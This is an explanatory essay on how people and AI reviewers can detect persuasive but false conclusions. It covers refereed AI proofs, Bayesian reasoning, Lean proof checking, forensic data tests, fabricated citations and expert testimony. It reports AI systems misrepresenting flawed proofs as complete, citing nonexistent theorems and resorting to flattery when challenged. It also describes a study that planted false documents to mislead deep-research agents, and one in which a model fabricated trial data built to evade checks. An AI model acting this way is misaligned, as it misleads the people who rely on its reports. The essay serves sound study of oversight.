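# Detecting persuasive but false conclusions from AI systems and human experts

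## Why a convincing conclusion can be false

Most of what people believe about medicine, engineering or mathematics comes from experts, and hardly anyone can redo the experts' work. A patient does not rerun the trial behind a prescription. AI systems have widened the gap between what people are told and what they can check, because they now write long, expert-looking arguments on demand, and some of those arguments are both new and right. Detecting persuasive but false conclusions means deciding which arguments to accept when one could not have produced them. Philosophers have treated this as a question about testimony and expertise, journal editors know it as peer review, and AI safety researchers study it as part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them.

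A test from June 2026 is a fairly clear example of the problem. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Thirty mathematicians refereed the answers without knowing which system wrote which. Problem 5 was to determine whether a process described by a heat equation with random noise and a sharp push at zero can have more than one statistical steady state. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. One of them, Jonathan Mattingly, wrote that the proof took the right mix of people, since some had the idea for it and others knew how to get the estimates.

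Two of the four systems returned what looked like a full proof. The proof from ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team, was correct, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but the proof was wrong. The system handled the easy half correctly, then misstated a known result it cited for the hard half. The result covers almost every starting state, but ChatGPT applied it to all of them. A second steady state, if there were one, could lie entirely among the exceptions, so the argument assumed away the possibility it was supposed to rule out. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

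Both documents reach the same correct answer, but the claim that the ChatGPT document proves it is false. The referees had to judge that claim.

A reviewer is any person or AI system that has to decide whether to accept someone else's conclusion. A persuasive error is a false conclusion presented so well that a reviewer is likely to accept it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Accepting a false conclusion is a false acceptance, and flagging a sound one as false is a false alarm. (Papers use "false positive" for either, depending on whether the writer thinks of the reviewer as looking for truths or for errors.) Rejecting both proofs of Problem 5 would have avoided the false acceptance but would have raised a false alarm about the sound proof, whose new approach impressed the referees.

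Reading more carefully helps less than one might hope. The referees repeatedly found submissions that explained routine steps in meticulous detail but supported the hardest step only with an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation that did not support it. A non-expert can follow the routine steps and will naturally assume that the rest is equally sound.

The alternative is independent evidence, which does not depend on the source of the conclusion or on how well it is argued. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the geometer Larry Guth. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, which a reader with modest knowledge of geometry can confirm by checking the paper.

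*Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) describes the work of the computational biologist Thomas Burger, who distinguishes AI output that scientists will later test from AI output that they use as data. A drug candidate that a model proposes still has to work in an experiment. But if a model fills in missing measurements, the values it invents become part of the data that scientists would use to check the conclusion, so the check is no longer independent of the model.

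### Where persuasive errors come from

Some convincing but false conclusions are honest mistakes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. Such an error does not make a manuscript read any worse. The three withdrawals do not give an error rate, since they reflect only what someone noticed in the first day. The same release included a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions that would upset the expected behaviour of prime numbers, and number theorists had spent decades failing to rule them out. That proof has fared better, and Quanta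 Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that mathematicians have been posting ever simpler versions of it.

Experts miss such slips too. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard (2026) describes having two AI systems write an exposition of a theory he needed for his computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He read it through and missed a false claim. Logos, a group that builds a formal-proof tool, then gave an explicit counterexample.

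Other persuasive errors are unintended by-products of training or selection for approval. If a producer generates many conclusions and keeps the ones that reviewers like, it will keep some false ones that read well, and each further attempt is another chance to add one. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof's first batch of problems and, for some of them, chose the best of a few attempts by human judgement. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first believed its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by the community. OpenAI did not specify whether it had hand-picked that proof from several attempts, so the false acceptance may have come from an ordinary missed mistake rather than from selection. Scientific American described the bulk of that round's submissions as "very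 convincing nonsense".

Rewarding a model during training for answers that human raters like can have the same effect as selection, at a much larger scale. In *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise for things like user satisfaction and task completion, which are different from truth.

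Some persuasive errors are lies. A person or an AI system argues for a conclusion despite having good grounds to think it false, because getting it accepted serves some other end. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, treats AI hallucinations (plausible but fabricated output) as a distinct form of misinformation because no intent lies behind them. That seems right for an invented citation, but it can be hard to tell from the outside whether an error is intentional. Axios reports a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model turned to flattery and other persuasion techniques. This looks like bad faith, but training for user approval could plausibly produce the same behaviour without any intent to deceive.

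An error's origin affects how hard it is for a reviewer to find. An honest mistake can be anywhere, so spot checks have a fair chance of finding it. Selecting for reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they tend to overlook. A deceiver can put an error where a particular reviewer will not look, or prepare for the test in advance.

### When looking convincing is evidence

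A good argument can still be worth something as evidence. How much it is worth depends on a comparison that Bayes' rule makes exact. Take the odds that a conclusion is true, meaning the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A reviewer who finds the conclusion convincing should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

(chance that a true conclusion convinces) ÷ (chance that a false conclusion convinces)

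If a conclusion is equally likely to look convincing whether it is true or false, the ratio is one, and the reviewer learns nothing from finding it convincing, however strong the conviction. A mathematician quoted in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* said of AI answers, "right or wrong; they will always look convincing", which taken literally means a ratio of exactly one.

Suppose a reviewer faces 2,000 conclusions, half of them true. That share is plausible, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a passing grade on five of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. Suppose also that the reviewer finds 90% of the true conclusions and 30% of the false ones convincing, and accepts all of those. The reviewer then accepts 900 true conclusions and 300 false ones, so 75% of the convincing conclusions are true.

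Now suppose fluent writing becomes easy to produce, so that 85% of false conclusions are convincing. The true conclusions are as good as before and the reviewer is as careful, but a convincing conclusion is now true only 51% of the time, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from finding it convincing. If the conclusion also passes an independent test, one that 80% of true conclusions and 10% of false ones pass, the chance that it is true goes back up to about 89%.

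| What the reviewer accepts | True conclusions accepted | False acceptances | False alarms | Share of accepted conclusions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever convinces, when 30% of false conclusions do | 900 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Whatever convinces, when 85% of false conclusions do | 900 | 850 | 100 | 51% |
| Whatever convinces and also passes the test | 720 | 85 | 280 | 89% |

Nearly all of the recovery comes from the test. A reviewer who used only the test would be right on 88.9% of accepted conclusions, compared with 89.4% for one who also considered the writing. However, false alarms almost triple.

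The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that, among true conclusions and among false ones, those that read well are no more likely to pass the test than those that read badly. Otherwise, the two ratios can't be multiplied together. This assumption fails if the producer writes to pass the test as well as to persuade the reader. The second assumption is that a conclusion is initially as likely to be true as false. If only one in ten conclusions is true, one that convinces and passes the same test is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

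### The argument of "Phantom Evidence"

The rise from 30% to 85% is invented, but *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, July 2026) argues that generative AI pushes real science in that direction. The argument starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a genuine result looks convincing divided by the chance that a false one does. Genuine results mostly look convincing already, so the strength of a convincing result as evidence depends mainly on how often false results look convincing too. For a long time they rarely did, because persuasive work was hard to produce. Generative models remove that difficulty. Developers train them to produce text and images that people find plausible. Unless someone builds verification into the training, nothing forces the output to be true, so the paper counts hallucination as normal operation.

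Observers then make things worse by misjudging how surprising a convincing result is. In an illustration by Kamitani and Shirakawa, a generator keeps returning to a few typical patterns, so it produces a convincing output one time in fifty even when there is nothing to find. The observer mistakes that output for one hit among a million possibilities. If genuine results are convincing 90% of the time, the observer believes the likelihood ratio is 900,000 when it is really 45. If the researcher runs twenty independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of a convincing false result rises to about a third, which cuts the ratio to roughly 2.7. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between the believed ratio and the real one, measured on a logarithmic scale, "phantom evidence."

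Processing data cannot add information about the world that the data lacked. A conclusion therefore gains no new evidence from sharper images, better prose, or a grade from another model that sees only the finished output.

One example comes from neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person is seeing from recordings of brain activity. Recent methods pass the decoded signal to an image generator, which fills in whatever the signal leaves out. The result can look like a photograph even if the signal supplied little more than the object's category. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, genuine ones are only about 1.06 times as likely to pass a reviewer's check for realism. When the two kinds are equally common, a realistic picture is then genuine 51% of the time. A stronger test is whether the reconstruction can pick out the true image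 from a hundred candidates. If genuine ones do this 90% of the time and spurious ones succeed only by chance, or 1% of the time, genuine ones are about 90 times as likely to pass.

Even an identification test fails if it shares too much with the method it tests. In a reanalysis of a published study, Kamitani, Shirakawa and colleagues built images from a single set of decoded features and scored them in that same feature space. The images differed substantially from what the subjects had seen but still scored about 75%, where chance was 50%. In a separate pixel-by-pixel comparison, they scored near chance.

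The 95% and 90% figures are assumptions, and Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that the example comes from their own earlier work and that the reanalysis is a preprint under review. They cite weaker direct evidence that the link is broken in text. In a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, blinded reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts for genuine ones. The experiment tested whether people can spot machine writing, not whether they can spot a false claim.

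First Proof also gives some reason to doubt that genuine results nearly always look convincing. One referee called a correct solution to Problem 7 the most poorly written of the four, and another found ChatGPT's essentially flawless solution to Problem 6 "not well written". ChatGPT's rejected solution to Problem 8 was clearly written but lacked the crucial step. If this pattern held generally, good writing would be slight evidence against a proof, but 39 submissions are too few to tell.

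Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that, as models improve, how convincing a conclusion looks will become a better guide to whether it is true where training ties approval to truth, for instance through a formal proof checker. They expect this to fail where a model is trained against a check of its output alone, because the model then learns to pass the check. So "breaks the link" is too strong for fields that have an easy, independent test.

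There are roughly four views on what a reviewer can do. Some would test the conclusion against independent evidence and give little or no weight to the prose. Others would judge the source by its record or incentives, which raises the old problem of how a novice can choose between rival experts. A proposal from AI safety research has opposing sides argue before a judge, in the hope that whoever argues for the truth can expose the other side's errors. The fourth view is that the ability to persuade can exceed reviewers' ability to check, so beyond some point their approval is no longer a reliable sign that a conclusion is true.

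## The case for testing the conclusion against independent evidence

If a stranger says that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, a reviewer who could never have found those factors can still check the claim by multiplying them. The result doesn't depend on the stranger's reputation, motives or prose. People who favour testing the conclusion want reviewers to get as close to this kind of check as they can, and to give little or no weight to who is arguing or how well.

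The main reason is that better writing does not help a false conclusion pass a test whose result the writer cannot influence, so such a test keeps its value as AI systems learn to write better. And once a reviewer has a decisive result, the source's standing adds nothing. Nobody who has done the multiplication needs a famous number theorist to vouch for it. (A reputation may still help a reviewer decide what to test first.)

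Ignoring the source also protects true conclusions that look wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most of the field had long believed it, and it was assumed in hundreds of papers, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). A reviewer who judged the claim by its source's reputation would have had to weigh all that expert opinion against an AI system. But the disproof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, and the check works the same way whoever wrote the proof. OpenAI then asked two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis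 to help lead the effort to verify and explain the result.

The available methods, roughly from most to least conclusive, are machine-checked proof, rerunning code, reanalysing raw data, replication, consistency tests on reported numbers, and checking citations. A method that gives a more certain result may still test less of the conclusion. For example, a proof checker verifies only a formal statement, while a replication tests a whole scientific claim.

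### Machine-checked proof

A Lean user writes the theorem as code and then supplies a proof with every step explicit. A small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and previously proved theorems. The kernel will not accept an appeal to "standard arguments", which is all some First Proof submissions offered for their hardest step.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is a good example of the benefits of testing a conclusion against independent evidence. Waves can focus sharply, but in 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that extreme focusing never lasts long, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its most focused. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension using a newly constructed differential equation, which also settles two other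 central problems of analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) dates the final proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day.

OpenAI published both on 26 October and described its manuscripts as "raw research data", which outside experts still have to make sense of. With the Lean version, a reviewer can know that the formal statement is a theorem without waiting for those experts or following any step of the argument.

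Someone who knows Sogge's conjecture still has to compare it with the formal statement. A person or an AI system had to translate the conjecture into code, including definitions of a wave and of how concentrated it is, and the kernel uses whatever definitions it is given. A file that fixed the dimension at two would compile, but it would prove only the 2019 result. A file with an extra assumption that no wave satisfies would also compile, and would prove nothing of interest. The kernel cannot catch either mistake because it doesn't check whether the code matches the conjecture.

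Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes the statement. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the missing proof would reveal the error. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a theorem easier than it should be, because Lean will then accept the proof.

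Anyone who knows both Lean and mathematics would spot the zero. Other statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's human-checked library does not yet contain. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The crucial definitions take up around 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no family. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one off the list, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof.

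Sometimes the theorem checked in Lean is correct but is not the paper's main theorem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI promised to add more Lean files as it obtained them. Of the 290 results that had Lean code when Xena counted, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume the check covered more than it did. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

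The checker can fail too. Buzzard mentions a recent bug in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through. Lean's manual explains that the ordinary check guards against unfinished proofs and unintentional bugs but assumes that library authors are honest. The manual now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code and recommends checking them with a stricter tool called Comparator. The reviewer writes the theorem in one file, leaving the proof blank, and the AI system's proof goes in another. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator can restrict the proof to a short list of permitted axioms and repeat the check with a second kernel, so that a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both kernels.

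Running the check can also take more computing power than a reviewer has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Rerunning, reanalysing and replicating

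Rerunning someone's code on their data shows whether it produces the published numbers, which can expose results that were made up or copied wrongly. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Three years later Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found a formula that left out five countries. Recalculating the spreadsheet would have repeated that omission and returned the same −0.1%.

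Herndon and his colleagues reanalysed the data, making their own choices about what to include and how to average it, and got average growth of 2.2%. The faulty formula explained only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from years that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out, and from their giving each country equal weight however long it had been in debt. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended the weighting. So a reanalysis can show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, but it may not show whose choices were right, and it relies on the data being real.

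Replication tests a conclusion against new data. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. All of the originals had convinced reviewers at leading journals. A failed replication does not prove the original false, since the second team may have had too few subjects or changed something that mattered. A successful one can repeat the first team's mistake if both rely on the same flawed measure. Replication is also slow, so it rarely helps a reviewer who has to decide within a month.

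### Impossible averages and invented patients

A reviewer without the code, the data or time for a replication can still check the printed numbers. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a test called GRIM (for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") that requires only an average and the number of people it is based on.

Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated something in whole numbers and that their average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A sum of 69 gives 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. A reviewer can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the subject.

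The explanation may be innocent. If one person skipped the question and the paper doesn't mention it, 19 ratings that add up to 66 do average 3.47. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 psychology articles they examined, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean, which seems far too many for fraud to be the usual cause.

GRIM also works only on small samples. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so someone who invents an ending at random has an 80% chance of getting caught. With 50 people the chance falls to 50%, and with 100 or more every ending is possible. A forger who knows about GRIM will choose a mean that passes.

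A forger has more chances to make mistakes in a larger dataset. The Second European Stroke Prevention Study ran from 1989 to 1995 and tested whether aspirin and dipyridamole could prevent further strokes in 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre, in the Dutch town of Almelo, reported 438 patients. As Igiogbe (2026) recounts in *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?*, a court confirmed that at least 349 of them had never taken part. The neurologist in charge had taken the identities of real stroke patients from his clinic and made up their trial records.

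The Almelo records contained no minor side effects, although dipyridamole is known to cause headaches. If one patient in fifty had a minor side effect on average, the chance of seeing none among 438 patients would be about one in 7,000 (0.98 to the power of 438). Blood pressure and lab results varied too little between patients and from one visit to the next. Some follow-up assessments fell on weekends, against the study's rules.

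The trial's investigators became suspicious in June 1992 and audited the centre seven months later. An analysis of plasma proteins settled the matter in June 1993 by showing that all of the centre's blood samples were the same mixture of blood from a few people.

The full statistical analysis came in 2021, when researchers ran 838 tests on each centre's data and combined the results into a single score. Almelo was the second most unusual of the 60 centres, with a score that should occur about once in 14,000 trials if the data follow the patterns the software assumes. The software would have flagged Almelo as early as May 1991, thirteen months before anyone became suspicious. The analysis was blinded, but the researchers did it long after the fraud was public, so nobody knows whether it would have led to an earlier investigation. The most unusual centre was honest but had recruited unusually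 old and ill patients, so anyone who acted on the score alone would have accused its doctors first.

AI systems can fabricate data more carefully than the neurologist did. Igiogbe describes a 2025 study in JAMA Ophthalmology in which researchers asked GPT-4o, an older model, to invent data for three fictional eye studies. 34% of the forensic checks flagged the data as probably fabricated, partly because of familiar mistakes such as weekend appointments. When the researchers built a version with instructions to avoid those mistakes, the share fell to 5%, and four of its twelve datasets passed as authentic. The datasets were simple and the model had human help, so this falls some way short of faking a multi-centre trial. But a model that can run the standard tests on its own output can keep correcting the data until everything passes, so passing is very weak evidence that the data are real.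 The model still can't produce a blood sample or a patient who remembers the treatment, and a reviewer probably learns more by asking for those than by running another statistical test.

### Checking citations

A citation check is the weakest test because it shows only that the cited work exists. In First Proof, ChatGPT's failed proof of Problem 5 cited a real result but misapplied it. However, the check is quick and needs almost no expertise.

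Even people who test conclusions against independent evidence miss errors. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper, and the journal later asked him about a reference that the tool had made up. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) reports that this near-miss led Topaz to investigate how often such references get through.

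In a May 2026 letter in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research, that had appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works, 4,046 of the 97.1 million references the team could check were fabricated, and these were spread over 2,810 papers.

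False alarms are the main difficulty at this scale. A system that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000 would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fakes the team reported. Genuine references often fail to match a database, for instance because someone shortened the title. The team therefore checked in several layers, used a language model to separate fabrications from formatting differences, and had independent human reviewers validate the results.

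Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the system was 91% accurate. If this is the share of flagged references that were fake, around 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate how many fakes the system missed, and that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. The true number of fakes could well be higher.

The rise since 2023 is too steep for such errors to explain easily. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The "12-fold" rise in most headlines refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 56.9. The sharpest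 increase began in mid-2024, roughly when journals would have been publishing papers written with AI tools. The audit could not establish the cause, and paper mills (companies that sell fake research) may account for some of it. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which looks more like carelessness than fraud, but one surgical paper had 18 out of 30.

By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Review articles, which medical guidelines draw on heavily, had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles. A fabricated reference does not make a paper's own findings false, but these had got past authors, peer reviewers and editors, and a fairly mechanical check found them. Defenders of testing can fairly say that the problem with this method is that people seldom use it.

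### Conclusions with no quick test

Most conclusions are harder to check than a reference list. OpenAI's announcement of 26 October included a third result, on whether quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The results in mathematics and computer science came with Lean versions. 杨 reports that OpenAI relied on review by experts, including a Nobel laureate, for the physics result.

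Conclusions are harder to test outside mathematics and theoretical physics. Nobody can test today whether a new drug is safe over twenty years, or whether a tax will reduce poverty. Comparing a source's earlier forecasts with what happened may help, but that tests the source rather than the conclusion.

One reply is that untestable conclusions usually rest on testable claims. For a forecast about a tax, a reviewer can check the current income figures, rerun the model and look up the earlier studies it uses. The forecast could pass all these checks and still be wrong, but if a part that the argument depends on fails, that is often enough to reject the argument. However, the reviewer has to know which parts the argument depends on, and a novice often will not.

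Reviewers can also make the producer do more of the work by refusing to consider a conclusion until it comes with data, code or a formal proof. AI makes this demand more reasonable, now that OpenAI can formalise a major proof in a day. Topaz wants publishers to run automated reference checks on every manuscript before peer review. He told 林 that the technology is ready and that the obstacles are cost and publishers' established practices.

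I think it is fair to say that the objection survives in a narrower form.

 

A mathematician can leave a conjecture open for years, but a doctor who declines to accept an untested conclusion is still making a decision, and may be turning down a treatment that works. Even where a test exists, most people have to trust whoever ran it, as newspaper readers do when they read that a computer has checked a proof. Few reviewers can read Lean, a language used for computer-checked proofs, and fewer have a computer with the 500 gigabytes of memory that a check can require.

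### Planted evidence

Testing also fails if someone has tampered with the evidence. This matters more as reviewers leave the search for evidence to "deep research" agents, AI systems that run many web searches and write up what they find. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a planted document misleads these agents.

Zhu and colleagues took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and created one false conclusion for each. People checked every conclusion against authoritative sources to confirm that it was false. A language model wrote documents supporting each conclusion in the style of a research paper, news article, blog or social media post, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low prestige. The researchers put the 5,933 documents that remained after filtering among the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow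 and WebThinker, each running on three different language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

No report did without a planted document, but with one, an average of 54.7% did across the six combinations. Adding more documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five, and other changes had larger effects.

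| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Agent meets the documents before it starts its research | 40.5% |
| During the research | 44.2% |
| Just before it writes the report | 85.5% |
| Documents look like research papers | 61.0% |
| Blogs | 53.0% |
| News articles | 44.0% |
| Social media posts | 37.5% |
| High-prestige institution | 61.0% |
| Medium-prestige institution | 57.7% |
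| Low-prestige institution | 46.2% |

So the agents responded to presentation and apparent source, which this approach is supposed to ignore. Google's Gemini Deep Research did too. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its search results, so they gave it the documents directly. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents seemed to come from high-prestige institutions, 46% when the prestige was medium and 8% when it was low. These figures show the risk once an agent has encountered a planted document. The experiment did not test how often that happens on the open web.

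Defenders of testing can reply that the agents never tested anything and only collected documents that asserted a conclusion. Such a document is testimony, even if it looks like a journal article. The auditors tested the false conclusions by checking the records where a real study or institution would have to appear.

The models seem able to do this when checking is their only task. Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search examine each document, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Because the documents were selected this way, the models' agreement does not show how reliable such checkers are in general. But the five included all three models that ran the research agents. Those three had judged the documents misleading when asked to check them, yet often relied on them when asked to write a report.

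Building the check into the research helped only partly. On DeerFlow, between 60% and 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues first added an instruction to treat everything as unverified until independent evidence confirmed it, which lowered the range to 37–57%. When they instead had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, the range was 20–58%. With both defences it was 15–62%, and the model at 62% did worse than it had with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation. To avoid this, a reviewer needs evidence from sources that the person planting documents cannot reach, and has to decide which archives, laboratories and registries qualify.

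## The case for judging the source

Reviewers already judge sources when they choose which archives and laboratories to rely on, and for many conclusions they have little else to go on. A patient who gets opposite advice from two surgeons cannot redo either surgeon's reasoning, but may be able to find out how each surgeon's earlier operations went, whether other surgeons agree, and who makes money from the operation. People who favour judging the source think such facts can justify accepting a conclusion even when the reviewer cannot assess the argument for it.

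In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He is answering John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that the novice lacks those reasons, but replies that the novice can still have good grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better. In the same way, a juror who did not see a crime can learn that one witness was at the scene and that the other has poor eyesight.

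### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman starts with how the experts perform in argument. A novice can't assess most of their premises or tell how well those premises support the conclusion. But if one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other never manages a reply, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman puts much less weight on how quick and smooth the replies are, since a well-coached witness can reply that way too. Performance in argument is the easiest kind of evidence to fake, especially now that fluent writing takes so little effort.

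A novice can also ask how many other experts agree, or look at degrees, accreditations and ratings. Goldman treats these appraisals as another form of agreement, because an authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and facts it accepts.

Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' analysts were wrong, since companies may fund analyses mainly of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a novice with no other evidence should put more trust in the expert who has nothing to gain. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to deal with, because anyone the novice asks for a second opinion has it too.

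Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have worked out the answers themselves, because a claim can be out of a novice's reach at one time and obvious later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. Similarly, someone who could never have repaired an air conditioner can tell that it works again. If a doctor repeatedly picks the one medicine out of thousands that cures the patient, the doctor is probably not just lucky.

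Records like these can support trust in people whom nobody has scored, because an expert with a proven record can train others and vouch for colleagues. But Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally be able to find the records of the two experts they are judging, and that jurors have no opportunity to look.

### When a second expert's agreement counts

Goldman argues that the expert with more supporters isn't necessarily more credible, because those supporters may have no opinions of their own. A guru's devoted followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than one. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when more people repeat it.

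He makes this precise with the same likelihood ratio that measures how much evidence a convincing argument provides. Call the conclusion H and the experts X and Y. A reviewer who learns that X believes H should first multiply the odds that H is true by the ratio for X's belief.

On learning that Y believes H as well, the reviewer should multiply the odds again, by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

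Y's agreement adds weight only if this second ratio is greater than one, which means that when X believes H, Y must be more likely to agree if H is true than if it is false. A follower who always agrees with X does so with probability 1 either way, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right.

For example, suppose claim H is initially as likely to be true as false, and experts X and Y are each right 80% of the time. If X endorses H, its probability rises to 80%. If Y independently reaches the same answer, the probability rises to 94%. If Y partly depends on X, and would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, it rises only to 86%. If Y always agrees with X, it stays at 80%.

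Y can meet the condition by running a separate experiment, or by checking X's reasons and finding no flaws. Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to be critical enough of one another for their agreement to count. But when experts are divided fairly evenly, a small group whose members think for themselves may outweigh a larger, less independent one, and a novice may be unable to tell which is which.

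David Coady, whose criticisms Alves and Posselt survey in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, argued in 2006 that a dependent opinion can add something. He thinks Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples of the guru and the rumour unconvincing. Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, or siding with the view that more experts hold. He still thinks Goldman is partly right, and he explains why using the economics of information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them and disregard their own information.

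A related argument by Jennifer Lackey helps show how a copied opinion could count as evidence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates it with a student who cheats in a logic exam. The student sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad have the other, but also saw Chad copy from Beth. If Chad copied blindly, there is effectively one opinion on each side. But if Chad first checked that Beth was good at logic, his copying is evidence about Beth, and therefore about her answer.

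The effect can be fairly large. Suppose the student thinks Beth is equally likely to be good at logic or to be guessing. If she is good at logic, she is right 90% of the time, and if she is guessing, she is right half the time. Before the student learns what Chad did, Beth's answer is 70% likely to be correct. Suppose also that Chad would copy a good logician 80% of the time and a guesser only 20% of the time. If he copies her answer, that probability rises to 82%, even though he never looked at the question.

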